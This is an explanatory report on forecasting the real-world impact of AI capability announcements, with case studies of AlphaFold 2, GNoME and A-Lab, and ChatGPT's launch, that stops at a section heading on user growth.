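# Judging how much an AI capability announcement will matter

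## From announcement to real-world effect

An AI capability announcement is a public claim by a developer or research group that an AI system can do something new, or do something familiar much better. Laboratories make these claims in blog posts, papers, product launches and the technical documents that accompany a new model. Hospital managers, investors, regulators and software engineers then have to decide, sometimes within days, whether to change their plans, and few can test the system in that time. They need a forecast of the announcement's real-world effect, meaning a measured change outside the test, such as more software flaws fixed or different wages.

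Most announcements bundle several claims, some better supported than others. In May 2026 Google launched a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, together with an app for running agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Google reported that a team of these agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Within days Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who write a newsletter on AI's effects, and three colleagues criticized the claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* The "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google did not disclose how many attempts it took to write. Google said the final run needed no human correction, but never defined what would count as a correction. Undergraduates often write toy operating systems as coursework, so public code is easy to find, and Google reported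 no check for copying. It did not release the prompt, the code or the logs.

The agents also worked inside a harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. This harness gave the agents specialised roles and included one agent to catch cheating. Nobody outside Google could tell whether its engineers had tuned the harness to this one task. The critics credited Google with publishing the exact bill ($916.92), and they took the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long stretches without getting stuck. That finding is real, but it is much narrower than the claim that AI can now build complex software cheaply.

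### Five links

For an announcement to change anything outside the laboratory, five things normally have to hold:

1. The result is true: the system did what the developer reports, under the conditions the developer reports.
2. It holds beyond the test, on work that the developer did not choose.
3. People can get the system at a cost below what it is worth to them.
4. They adopt it.
5. Outcomes change because they did.

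The later links come from an older theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan and Kapoor apply that theory to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish four stages: invention (new methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider process through which adoption rises). Diffusion may require firms, norms and laws to change. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan pairs each stage with a kind of evidence. He lists benchmarks for invention, uplift studies (which compare people working with and without a tool) for innovation, surveys of use for adoption, and economic indicators for diffusion. A benchmark score on launch day is therefore evidence about invention, weaker evidence about innovation, and hardly any evidence about adoption or diffusion.

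The second link fails more often than a high score would lead one to expect. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* makes the point that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complex, contextual work of a profession. Even the size of an advance is hard to read off a score. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that benchmark points are not equal units, so a small step in score can be a giant leap in ability, or the reverse. (Comparing a result with the earlier trend, which gives its step size in months of progress, helps with this but does not cure it.)

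The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* (2025) cites two medical studies. In the first, doctors diagnosing from written case reports were right 74% of the time unaided and 76% with AI assistance, while the AI alone reached 90%. Written cases are tidier than real patients, so the 90% doesn't show how well the AI would do in practice. A bigger problem is that giving doctors a tool that outscored them barely improved their answers. The second study, a large randomised trial, found that AI support raised cancer detection by 29% with no increase in false positives. This is much stronger evidence of real-world effect because the trial measured something close to the outcome itself.

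Cost, the third link, can change quickly. The same primer quotes an OpenAI manager's figure of a 99% fall in model prices over 18 months. That figure comes from a vendor, but even a much smaller fall could make a result that is too expensive to use this year affordable next year.

A capability can be widely available but rarely used. In a September 2025 guide to their framework, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Hundreds of millions of people had ChatGPT at the time. Even a widely used tool may not change outcomes if it speeds up a step other than the bottleneck, the slowest step between a capability and its effect. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly find that earlier technology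 has already sped up the steps that AI handles well, while regulation or other outside constraints hold back the rest. They add that in legal services, both sides can use the gain to escalate against each other, with little benefit to anyone else.

### Multiplying the links

Suppose a company announces a model that catches 95% of dangerous drug combinations in hospital prescriptions. A hospital pharmacist should first ask for the baseline, which is the older method or model to compare it with. If her current software catches 93%, the improvement is two percentage points. Next, she should look for an independent check, which is a test of the claim by people who neither made it nor gain from its success. She also needs a reference class, a set of past cases she considers similar, such as earlier announcements of medical software. The share of those cases with a given outcome is the base rate,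 and she should start from it before considering anything particular to this product.

Suppose she ends up with the probabilities in the first column below, for fewer patients harmed within three years.

| Link | Her estimate | If the tool is strong | If the tool is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is true | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| It holds beyond the test | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| Useful cost | 85% | 95% | 75% |
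| Hospitals adopt it | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Fewer patients come to harm | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| **All five** | **30%** | **73%** | **10%** |

Each link looks likely, but the probability that all five hold is only 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.30. This is the main reason plausible announcements so often have little effect.

The 30% is also probably too low. Multiplication gives the right answer only if each number is the probability of that link *given that the earlier ones held*, but people usually judge each link on its own. The links share causes, since a good tool is more likely to pass outside tests, to win over hospitals and to prevent harm. The right-hand columns show how much this matters. If the pharmacist thinks the tool is equally likely to be strong or weak, every link still averages out to her original estimate, but the chance of the whole chain is the average of 73% and 10%,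 about 41%. A sceptic can exploit the same mistake to make any story look hopeless, by splitting it into enough steps and giving each an 80% chance without conditioning on the earlier ones.

A result can also matter by a route that skips some of the links. A drug regulator might run the hypothetical tool over old patient records and discover an unknown interaction, even if no hospital bought it. If that route has an independent 10% chance of reducing harm, the overall figure rises from 41% to about 47%. In practice, the most important such route is misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan grant in a second essay of May 2026, on government intervention, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar point about science, where a few laboratories can produce a discovery that affects everyone.

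### Grading what happened

Learning from past announcements requires sorting their outcomes by rules an outsider could apply. Four grades are enough. The cut-offs between grades are conventions, and the most important thing is to set them before looking at a case.

| Grade | Test | Rough level on Silver's scale |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting effect | The central claim failed an independent check, or the result does not meet the test for durable improvement | 1–3 |
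| Durable improvement | A year or more later, people outside the developer still use the result or its direct successor, and a published measure of cost, speed, quality or errors has moved against the baseline | 4–5 |
| Transformative within a field | More than half of a field's practitioners use it for a core task, or the field's main output or unit cost has changed at least twofold against the earlier trend | 6–7 |
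| Transformative across the economy | National statistics for several unrelated sectors show it: productivity growth at least one percentage point a year above trend for three years, or a comparable shift in jobs or wages, which independent economists attribute mainly to the advance | 8–10 |

The grades measure size only. An advance that doubled the cost of fraud would count as much as one that halved it.

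The last column refers to the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in *On the Edge* (2024). Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the definition in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Levels run from 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, to 10, a technology that opens a new epoch for the planet. A 5 is a commercial success that matters in its own category. A 6 disrupts its field (Post-it notes are at the bottom of the range, the video recorder near the top). A 7 is among the inventions of the decade, and an 8 is a candidate for invention of the century, such as electricity or the internet. The scale is logarithmic, and Silver says 6s occur about ten times as often as 7s. If the scale is taken literally, 8s are a hundred times rarer than 6s, which gives a base rate for judging claims that an invention is an 8.

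The scale's definitions provide no test for settling disagreements over ratings. For example, Silver puts the blockchain in the 7s, while Mowshowitz, after polling his readers, gives it a low 6 at best. However, the scale separates electricity from the end of human dominance, whereas the four grades put both in the same category.

Forecasters have also used the scale to rate whole technologies. In spring 2026, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave probabilities for AI's level by 2040. Experts put 35% on level 8, 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave almost the same probabilities. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the mean expected level had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.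 So the typical expert thinks AI as a whole will probably rank with electricity or higher. Most single announcements could still have no lasting effect, since a technology can reach level 8 through thousands of modest improvements and a handful of large ones.

Every grade needs a date because the right grade can change over time. Mowshowitz concedes that AI had not yet had the impact of a typical 7 when he wrote, but in the same post he calls at least an 8 inevitable from the next, still unreleased generation of models, once their costs have fallen and people have learned to use them properly. Use of ChatGPT's thinking models jumped only when GPT-5 began to choose the mode automatically, so a verdict on adoption would have changed within a few months. A dated grade, such as "durable improvement as of October 2026", can be checked. For an announcement less than a year old, any grade above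 the lowest is provisional.

### Two ways to be wrong

A reader can believe an empty claim or dismiss a real one. These mistakes harm different people, and often not the person who made them. When a hospital buys a tool that does not work, the hospital loses money and patients may be harmed. Investors lose too, as do workers whose employer cut their jobs because of a demonstration. In a milder case, people in charge of AI strategy at various firms told Narayanan and Kapoor that hype had made them second-guess approaches that were working.

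Dismissing a real advance harms the patients who would have benefited from it and, if the advance helps attackers, everyone who prepared their defences too late. Commentators who dismissed it usually face no consequences.

Two people can agree on the probability of an effect and rightly act differently, because the threshold for preparing depends on their circumstances. Preparing makes sense when the probability exceeds the resources it would take divided by the loss it would avert. Suppose a small team maintains a widely used piece of software, and a laboratory claims that its new model finds security flaws. If a precautionary review takes one week and would avert a loss equal to twenty weeks' work, the review is worth doing at any probability above 5%. A hospital that would have to replace a working system for a gain only slightly larger than the expense might need a probability of 80%.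 Better evidence changes the probability but not these thresholds. The size of the change depends on the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

### Will the lag shrink?

The largest disagreement about announcements concerns the last two links. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the technology. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. They therefore argue that people should not adopt their view because GPT-5 disappointed in 2025, or abandon it because of a breakthrough tomorrow. They also point to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*. In 2021 he predicted the next few years' technology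 very accurately but, as he has acknowledged, was mostly wrong about its social effects.

Scott Alexander, another contributor to *AI 2027*, accepts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) that diffusion is very hard, but argues that AI could remove some of the barriers itself. He notes that the personal computer took about 20 years to spread. Much of that delay came from the need for IT departments, security specialists and custom software, and a sufficiently capable AI could do this work. He defines a "diffusion gap" between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He considers regulation the strongest argument for a longer gap. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also lists slow diffusion first among the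 theses it disputes. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens raises a different objection, that gradual effects would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, since a slow transformation can still be of a new kind.

The two sides disagree less about effects over two or three years than their rhetoric suggests. Alexander's estimates imply a 75% chance that the gap lasts at least three years, and the gap begins only once AI can do nearly all knowledge work. For an announcement about customer service or contract review, both views support caution about expecting large economic effects soon.

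Clark disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI research. A laboratory that builds a better research tool can start using it the same day, with no customers to persuade and little regulation in the way, and the tool then affects how soon the next advance comes. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) writes that he now reluctantly expects AI to automate AI research from end to end. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he sees evidence that outsiders do not, but he also has a stake in the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to this, and argued that self-improvement would not remove the external bottlenecks anyway. In a footnote, they allow that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems do come to improve themselves.

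## AlphaFold 2 and GNoME: two scientific announcements from one laboratory

People who cannot test a system themselves often rely on the reputation of whoever announced it. Comparing two announcements from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helps show how well this works. On 30 November 2020 the laboratory, then called DeepMind, announced that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them. On 29 November 2023 it announced that another program, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystals. Different teams at the same company did the research, and *Nature* published both sets of results. Biologists now use AlphaFold routinely, while GNoME's crystals have so far had little measured effect. A careful reader could have seen part of the reason for this difference on the day of each announcement.

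### A blind contest

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can find the order of the amino acids cheaply because it follows from DNA. But Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that measuring the shape of one protein takes months to years and costs perhaps $100,000 or more. Biologists have measured the shapes of about 130,000 distinct proteins since the 1970s, but they know the sequences of hundreds of millions. A program that could work out the shape from the sequence would fill that gap, and researchers had been trying to write one for about 50 years.

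Since 1994 they had also been testing their attempts in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimentalists have just measured, or are still measuring, and have not published. Entrants receive the sequence and have about three weeks to return a prediction, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. They can submit up to five for each protein. Independent scientists then compare the predictions with the measured shape. About 100 teams from more than 20 countries took part in the 2020 round, CASP14, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020).

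CASP's main score is the global distance test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the formula, which averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place when the predicted shape is laid over the measured one. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and an atom is one or two ångströms across.) If a prediction places 70% of amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores 89.5. CASP's organisers treat a prediction that scores about 90 as comparable to an experimental result, because the remaining differences are about as large as the errors in the experiments.

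AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports a median of 87.0 on the hardest proteins, which have no recognisable relative among the known shapes. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that 58 of 92 protein domains (parts that fold as a unit) scored above 90.

AlphaFold's lead over the runner-up was also unusually large. CASP ranks teams by adding up how many standard deviations their predictions lie from the average for each target. AlphaFold scored 244.0 and the runner-up 90.8, though this doesn't mean AlphaFold was 2.7 times as accurate. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares them on a simpler scale, the TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match. AlphaFold averaged 0.91, and the next-best group, from David Baker's laboratory, averaged 0.74. For the hardest proteins, the figures were 0.84 and 0.61.

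How far AlphaFold 2 was ahead of the trend depends on which years are used to set the trend. Hill and Stein report that winning teams' average GDT scores rarely passed 40 up to 2016, then reached nearly 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold entered, and nearly 90 in 2020. If scores had kept rising by about 10 points a year, as they did from 2016 to 2018, they would have reached 80 in 2020, so AlphaFold 2 was roughly 12 months ahead of that trend. At the slower pace before 2016, a score of 90 was still decades away. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, had this longer record in mind when he said that the advance had come decades before many in the field would have predicted.

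### Why the contest was strong evidence

When a developer runs its own test, the system may have seen the answers during training. The developer may also choose cases that suit the system, report the best of many attempts or score the results generously. None of this requires dishonesty. CASP made all of it difficult, because the answers were unpublished, the organisers chose the proteins, the rules capped the number of entries and outsiders scored the results. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* also notes that a recently solved structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets. Most tests overstate how well a system will do in ordinary use, but CASP probably understated it.

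Some invented numbers show how much a blind test can add. Suppose a biologist had thought before the contest that there was a 10% chance of any program being this accurate. An accurate program might score above 90 in a blind test 90% of the time, and one that was not might do so 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 90, and a score above 90 raises her estimate from 10% to 91%. If the developer had chosen and scored the test itself, a weak program might have done equally well 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be only 3, and the same score would raise her estimate to 25%.

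The contest left some room for doubt because DeepMind entered the category that allows human help, and its researchers intervened by hand on a few targets. One target was a transporter protein that switches between two shapes. The program kept producing the same shape, so the team changed the inputs until it produced the other. Jumper and colleagues describe these interventions and report that a later version did equally well without them, but their paper came out a year after the announcement.

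DeepMind had also not published a paper on the new system or released its code, and said only that it was exploring how to provide broader access. It acknowledged that it still had much to learn about how several proteins fit together and how proteins interact with DNA or small molecules, which include most drugs. CASP said in a note that its targets were single proteins or parts of them.

So on 30 November 2020 a careful reader could have been nearly certain of the result and fairly confident that it would hold for other single proteins, but could not have known who would be able to use the program. Arthur Levinson, a former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, said in DeepMind's announcement that the advance held much promise for speeding up drug discovery. This was an informed opinion, but the contest had not tested any of the claims about medicine.

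### What biologists did with the predictions

DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures free of charge in July 2021. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used it, according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*, which summarises an article by Google. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, whose group had been the runner-up. The prize is good evidence that scientists consider the work important, but it does not measure the work's effects.

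Counts of the papers that use AlphaFold 2 depend on whether they include indirect citations. Google DeepMind (2025) says that more than 200,000 papers have incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. This matches an estimate by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, who followed chains of citations and so included papers that cite a paper that cites AlphaFold. They found that about 41,000 papers cite AlphaFold's core publications directly, and that 68% of these, or roughly 28,000, do so for its methods. That is still a large number for a tool of this age.

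Two studies of AlphaFold's effects on research seem at first to disagree. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who build on AlphaFold submit 45–49% more experimentally measured structures. Hill and Stein counted all structures deposited in the public Protein Data Bank from 2017 to early 2024, excluding duplicates and a few special groups, and found that the rate barely changed after AlphaFold's release.

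The most likely explanation is that the first figure partly reflects which researchers adopt new tools. A laboratory that has just won a large grant might adopt AlphaFold and also measure more proteins, but it would have measured more even without AlphaFold. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this problem, but they say they cannot rule it out. Innovation Growth Lab, which published their study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind and says it kept full control of the analysis. Hill and Stein's total does not depend on who adopted the tool, so it is the better guide to the field's output, although their working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

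Even if AlphaFold did not increase the number of experiments, it changed how biologists carry them out. Most use X-ray crystallography, in which they shine X-rays through a crystal of the protein and work back from the resulting pattern to the protein's shape. This is much easier when they can start from a similar shape. Before 2021 that starting shape nearly always came from an earlier experiment on a related protein, so researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close relative than for other proteins. Hill and Stein found that the gap had shrunk to less than 10 points by early 2024. For proteins without a close relative, more than half of the starting shapes that researchers named came from AlphaFold.

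Biologists also did more research on proteins they had neglected. Hill and Stein compared well-documented proteins that already had a measured structure, about 8% of the total, with the rest, for which AlphaFold provided new information. Interest in the two groups had been growing at similar rates. After 2021, research on the proteins without a measured structure rose by 16–25% relative to the others, and by 2024 the difference was 35–40%. Papers about these proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes it less likely that something else caused the increase.

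One of the new papers came from Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies how sperm and egg join in zebrafish. The team knew of an essential protein on the egg but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that it and two other sperm proteins formed a complex that did the recognising. Their experiments confirmed this.

### Drugs are taking longer

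Hill and Stein ran the same comparison on an early step in drug development, in which chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no shift towards the proteins that AlphaFold had newly covered. However, their estimate is imprecise, and their data come mostly from published work, which leaves out much of what drug companies do internally, so they could have missed a large effect in those companies.

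Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already measured the structure of every protein worth targeting. They cite an estimate that as many as 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets and that approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure alone is not enough to start drug research. Before a company pays for binding tests, it wants evidence that the protein matters in a disease, which takes years of work with cells and animals. If they are right, the growth in basic research since 2021 is producing that evidence, and drug research will follow.

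The other evidence is also mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold as other papers in structural biology, but they found no such increase for the researchers who use it. This suggests that researchers may use AlphaFold in work that was already medically relevant more than it leads them to such work. A new drug usually takes 10–15 years to develop, so the lack of a wave of AlphaFold-derived approvals by 2026 is very weak evidence about its eventual effect on medicine.

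### How to count 2.2 million crystals

GNoME searches for inorganic crystals, the class of solids that includes semiconductors and many battery materials. It generates candidates, for instance by swapping one element for another in a known crystal, and a neural network estimates the energy of each. The energies of the most promising candidates are then recalculated with density functional theory, a slower, standard method based on quantum mechanics. The results help train the next version of the network.

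A crystal is called "stable" here if no other known substance, or mixture of substances, made of the same atoms in the same proportions has a lower calculated energy at absolute zero. If one does, the crystal could in principle turn into it and release energy. Stability in this narrow sense does not show whether anyone can make the crystal or whether it would be useful. Diamond is not stable by this definition, because graphite has a slightly lower energy under ordinary conditions, but diamonds exist and are useful. Many crystals that are stable might never form in a furnace, because something else forms first.

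The 2.2 million candidates are those that were more stable than anything in the earlier databases. Suppose the best known arrangement of certain atoms has an energy of −1.00 units and GNoME finds three others, at −1.02, −1.05 and −1.07. All three have a lower energy than the known arrangement, so all three add to the 2.2 million, but only the last is stable once the new candidates are also compared with one another. About 380,000 remained after this comparison, and later accounts such as One Giant Leap's *AI and the new materials boom* call these "particularly stable".

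Press coverage mostly used the larger number. The *Financial Times*, in a passage reproduced in Human Progress' *Google DeepMind researchers use AI tool to find 2mn new materials*, wrote that the set of crystals was more than 45 times larger than the number of such substances found in the history of science. With 380,000, the multiple falls to about eight. Readers did get the most important caveat that day, because the same passage said that the crystals were only theoretically stable and that nobody had made them.

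GNoME also had some real evidence in its favour. Its team leader, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, told reporters that it had learned from crystals with up to four elements but could find others with five or six. Keith Butler, a materials chemist at University College London who had no part in the work, said in Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) that this kind of generalisation matters because discovery means looking where nobody has looked before. But GNoME's predictions were judged against another calculation, not against physical measurements as in CASP.

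The GNoME paper included one comparison with experiment. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals it predicted, which suggests that the calculations can pick out real substances. However, the chemists made them without GNoME's help, so the number is little evidence of whether the list would help anyone find a new material. The 736 are also about 0.2% of the 380,000. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in this field, presents the gap between millions of predicted structures and several hundred real ones as the field's central problem.

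In April 2024 the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri assessed the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that hardly any product could use. The two chemists also objected to the word "materials", which in their field implies that a substance is good for something. They did think the method was promising, and wanted people who make and analyse crystals to be more involved. Google DeepMind stood by its own paper and pointed again to the hundreds of crystals that others had made. That reply addresses doubts about credibility better than doubts about novelty or usefulness.

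### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A second paper on the same day seemed to address the worry that the crystals existed only in a computer. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Cubuk and another Google DeepMind researcher were among the co-authors. Software proposed a recipe for each target based on published recipes for similar compounds. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and took an X-ray pattern of the product, which other software used to estimate what the product contained. If it contained too little of the target, the system tried a different recipe. The researchers reported that A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, or 71%, in 17 days.

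Even if all 41 had held up, this would have been a limited test of GNoME. The team chose the 58 targets because they looked promising, mainly from an older public database of computed materials, rather than at random from the 380,000. It used DeepMind's data as a further check on the targets' stability.

Forty days later, on 8 January 2024, chemists at Princeton and University College London posted a preprint disputing the result. The published version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, appeared in March. In it, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They wrote that the software that read the X-ray patterns was not yet reliable and that the predictions ignored disorder in the crystal structures.

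For a crystal with two similar metals, such as iron and chromium, a calculation normally assigns each metal its own positions in an ordered pattern. In a hot furnace, however, the atoms often share those positions at random, which is called disorder. The ordered version may look new because no database lists it, even if chemists have known the disordered version for decades. The two can also give very similar X-ray patterns, so software checking for the ordered version may mistake the disordered one for it. Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew.

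The A-Lab team responded formally in an *Author Correction* (2026). Szymanski and colleagues wrote that readers had misinterpreted their claims of novelty, and that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They revised the text accordingly and changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They also removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and judged 4 inconclusive. On these figures, A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

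This correction withdraws the claim of discovery but keeps the claim of synthesis, supported by a new analysis. That analysis deserves some weight because reviewers assessed it. It also shows that a largely automated laboratory can make most of a list of chosen compounds in under three weeks, which is useful even if none of the compounds is new. But it does not refute Leeman and colleagues on novelty, and most people who read about A-Lab in 2023 had heard that a robot was discovering materials. The correction came more than two years after the announcement, which was far too long to wait for the journal to settle the matter.

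### What was visible on each day

| | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | GNoME, November 2023 | A-Lab, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the cases? | Contest organisers | The developers | The developers |
| What was the standard? | Unpublished measurements | Calculated energies | X-ray patterns of the products |
| Who judged the results? | Outside scientists | The developers | The developers' own analysis |
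| Which rivals faced the same test? | About 100 teams | None in a shared contest | None |
| Was there a peer-reviewed paper? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row is surprising because AlphaFold had the weaker formal credentials when it was announced. It had a blog post and a contest result but no paper on the new system, while GNoME and A-Lab had both passed peer review at one of the world's leading journals. Reviewers usually judge whether a paper's methods and reasoning support its conclusions, but they rarely repeat the work. The A-Lab reviewers accepted a use of "novel" that specialists disputed within weeks. A blind test scored by outsiders, such as AlphaFold's contest, is much better evidence than peer review that a system does what its developer says.

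Few readers could have spotted the disorder problem on the day of the announcement, but any reader could have asked who was waiting for the result. Biologists had spent decades and large sums on individual protein structures, and a good prediction was useful as soon as they could download it. Materials chemists already had more computed candidates than they could make, so a longer list did not relieve their bottleneck. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that because data are scarce and synthesis is difficult, AI will not turn virtual predictions into real materials without chemical insight.

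On the day of each announcement, a reader could reasonably have given AlphaFold an 80% chance of becoming at least a durable improvement within three years, and GNoME a 15% chance. Most of the doubt about AlphaFold would have been about access. These numbers are easier to choose in hindsight, and a reader who knew little chemistry might fairly have given GNoME 30%.

### Grades as of October 2026

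AlphaFold 2 was transformative within a field, structural biology, because it cut the cost of obtaining a protein's approximate shape. A biologist can now download a predicted structure of an unmeasured protein for free, while an experiment might have cost $100,000. This grade depends on treating a prediction as a usable substitute for an experiment, which is not always right. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed very confidently were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also usually shows a protein in its default state, not in the shape it takes when a drug binds to it. Someone who counts only experimental structures would find the field's output unchanged and choose the grade "durable improvement" instead. AlphaFold's effect on drug development does not yet justify a grade above the lowest.

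This report rates GNoME as having no lasting effect, because nobody appears to have published a measure of cost, speed or quality in materials research that has changed because of it. Its calculations did not fail an independent check. GNoME is almost three years old, and by that age AlphaFold had already changed how crystallographers worked. However, GNoME's predictions take longer to test, since someone has to make a predicted crystal before anyone can use it.

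A-Lab gets the same grade for now, but its grade may be the first of the two to change. *The Precursor Genome* reports that the laboratory has since run 1,035 reactions between pairs of starting materials and recorded the conditions and outcome of each. Such records are scarce, and they could help predict which crystals chemists can make. A conference abstract by Recatala Gomez (2026), *A-Lab*, describes work on battery materials. If robots make synthesis cheap, GNoME's list could become far more valuable. The evidence to look for is a compound that a laboratory made because it was on GNoME's list and that outperforms the material it would replace.

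## ChatGPT: a minor release that became a mass product

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and a few tweets, whereas GNoME, a year later, came with a paper in *Nature* and a claim of 2.2 million crystals. The post described a free "research preview" meant to collect feedback, and warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers (OpenAI, 2022). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in a Twitter thread that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal", but that this was an early demo with many limitations. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduces the thread.

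### What its makers expected

Willison also quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, telling *Forbes* that nobody at the company had found ChatGPT especially useful. According to *Forbes*, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, and revived it in November after those tools failed to catch on with its own staff. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report that Willison (2023) quotes, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

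In a company podcast (OpenAI, 2025), head of research Mark Chen recalled that a colleague asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found about five of the answers acceptable. On the first day, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, thought the usage dashboard was broken. On the second he suspected a local craze in Japan, and on the third he was sure interest would die off. The host, Andrew Mayne, remembered Altman making much the same prediction at the staff Christmas party, several weeks after the launch.

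People tend to embellish stories like these after a success, but the decision to shelve the product is hard to explain if its makers expected a hit. Chen's explanation is that people who build models get used to them too quickly to see them as a newcomer would. OpenAI's staff knew better than anyone what the model could do, but this helped them very little in predicting how many people would want it.

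### How little the model had changed

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. It used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, but collected the data slightly differently. Developers could already use similar models. VentureBeat's launch-day report, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, covers ChatGPT alongside davinci-003, another new OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Mayne recalled that on OpenAI's own tests ChatGPT looked like "the same thing" as a model that had been out for months. So the step size was roughly zero, and a reader who judged the release by benchmarks alone would have ignored it.

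One change was in how the model answered. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored well with the second model. This training teaches a model few new facts, but makes it more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier model, replied that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. Anyone could notice the difference, but OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT did better.

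The other change was access, since ChatGPT was free, ran in a web browser and required no programming. GPT-3, the 2020 model that developers used through their own code, took about two years to reach a million subscribers, according to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022). This comparison exaggerates the effect of the interface, because GPT-3 was also a weaker model. A chat window was not enough by itself. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* mentions Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, which had flopped a few months earlier, and another Meta project, Galactica, which the company withdrew after three days. ChatGPT seems to have combined answers that were just good enough with almost no effort or expense for the user. Of the five links between an announcement and its effects, the release mainly changed the third and fourth, cost and adoption.

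### Growth in users and firms

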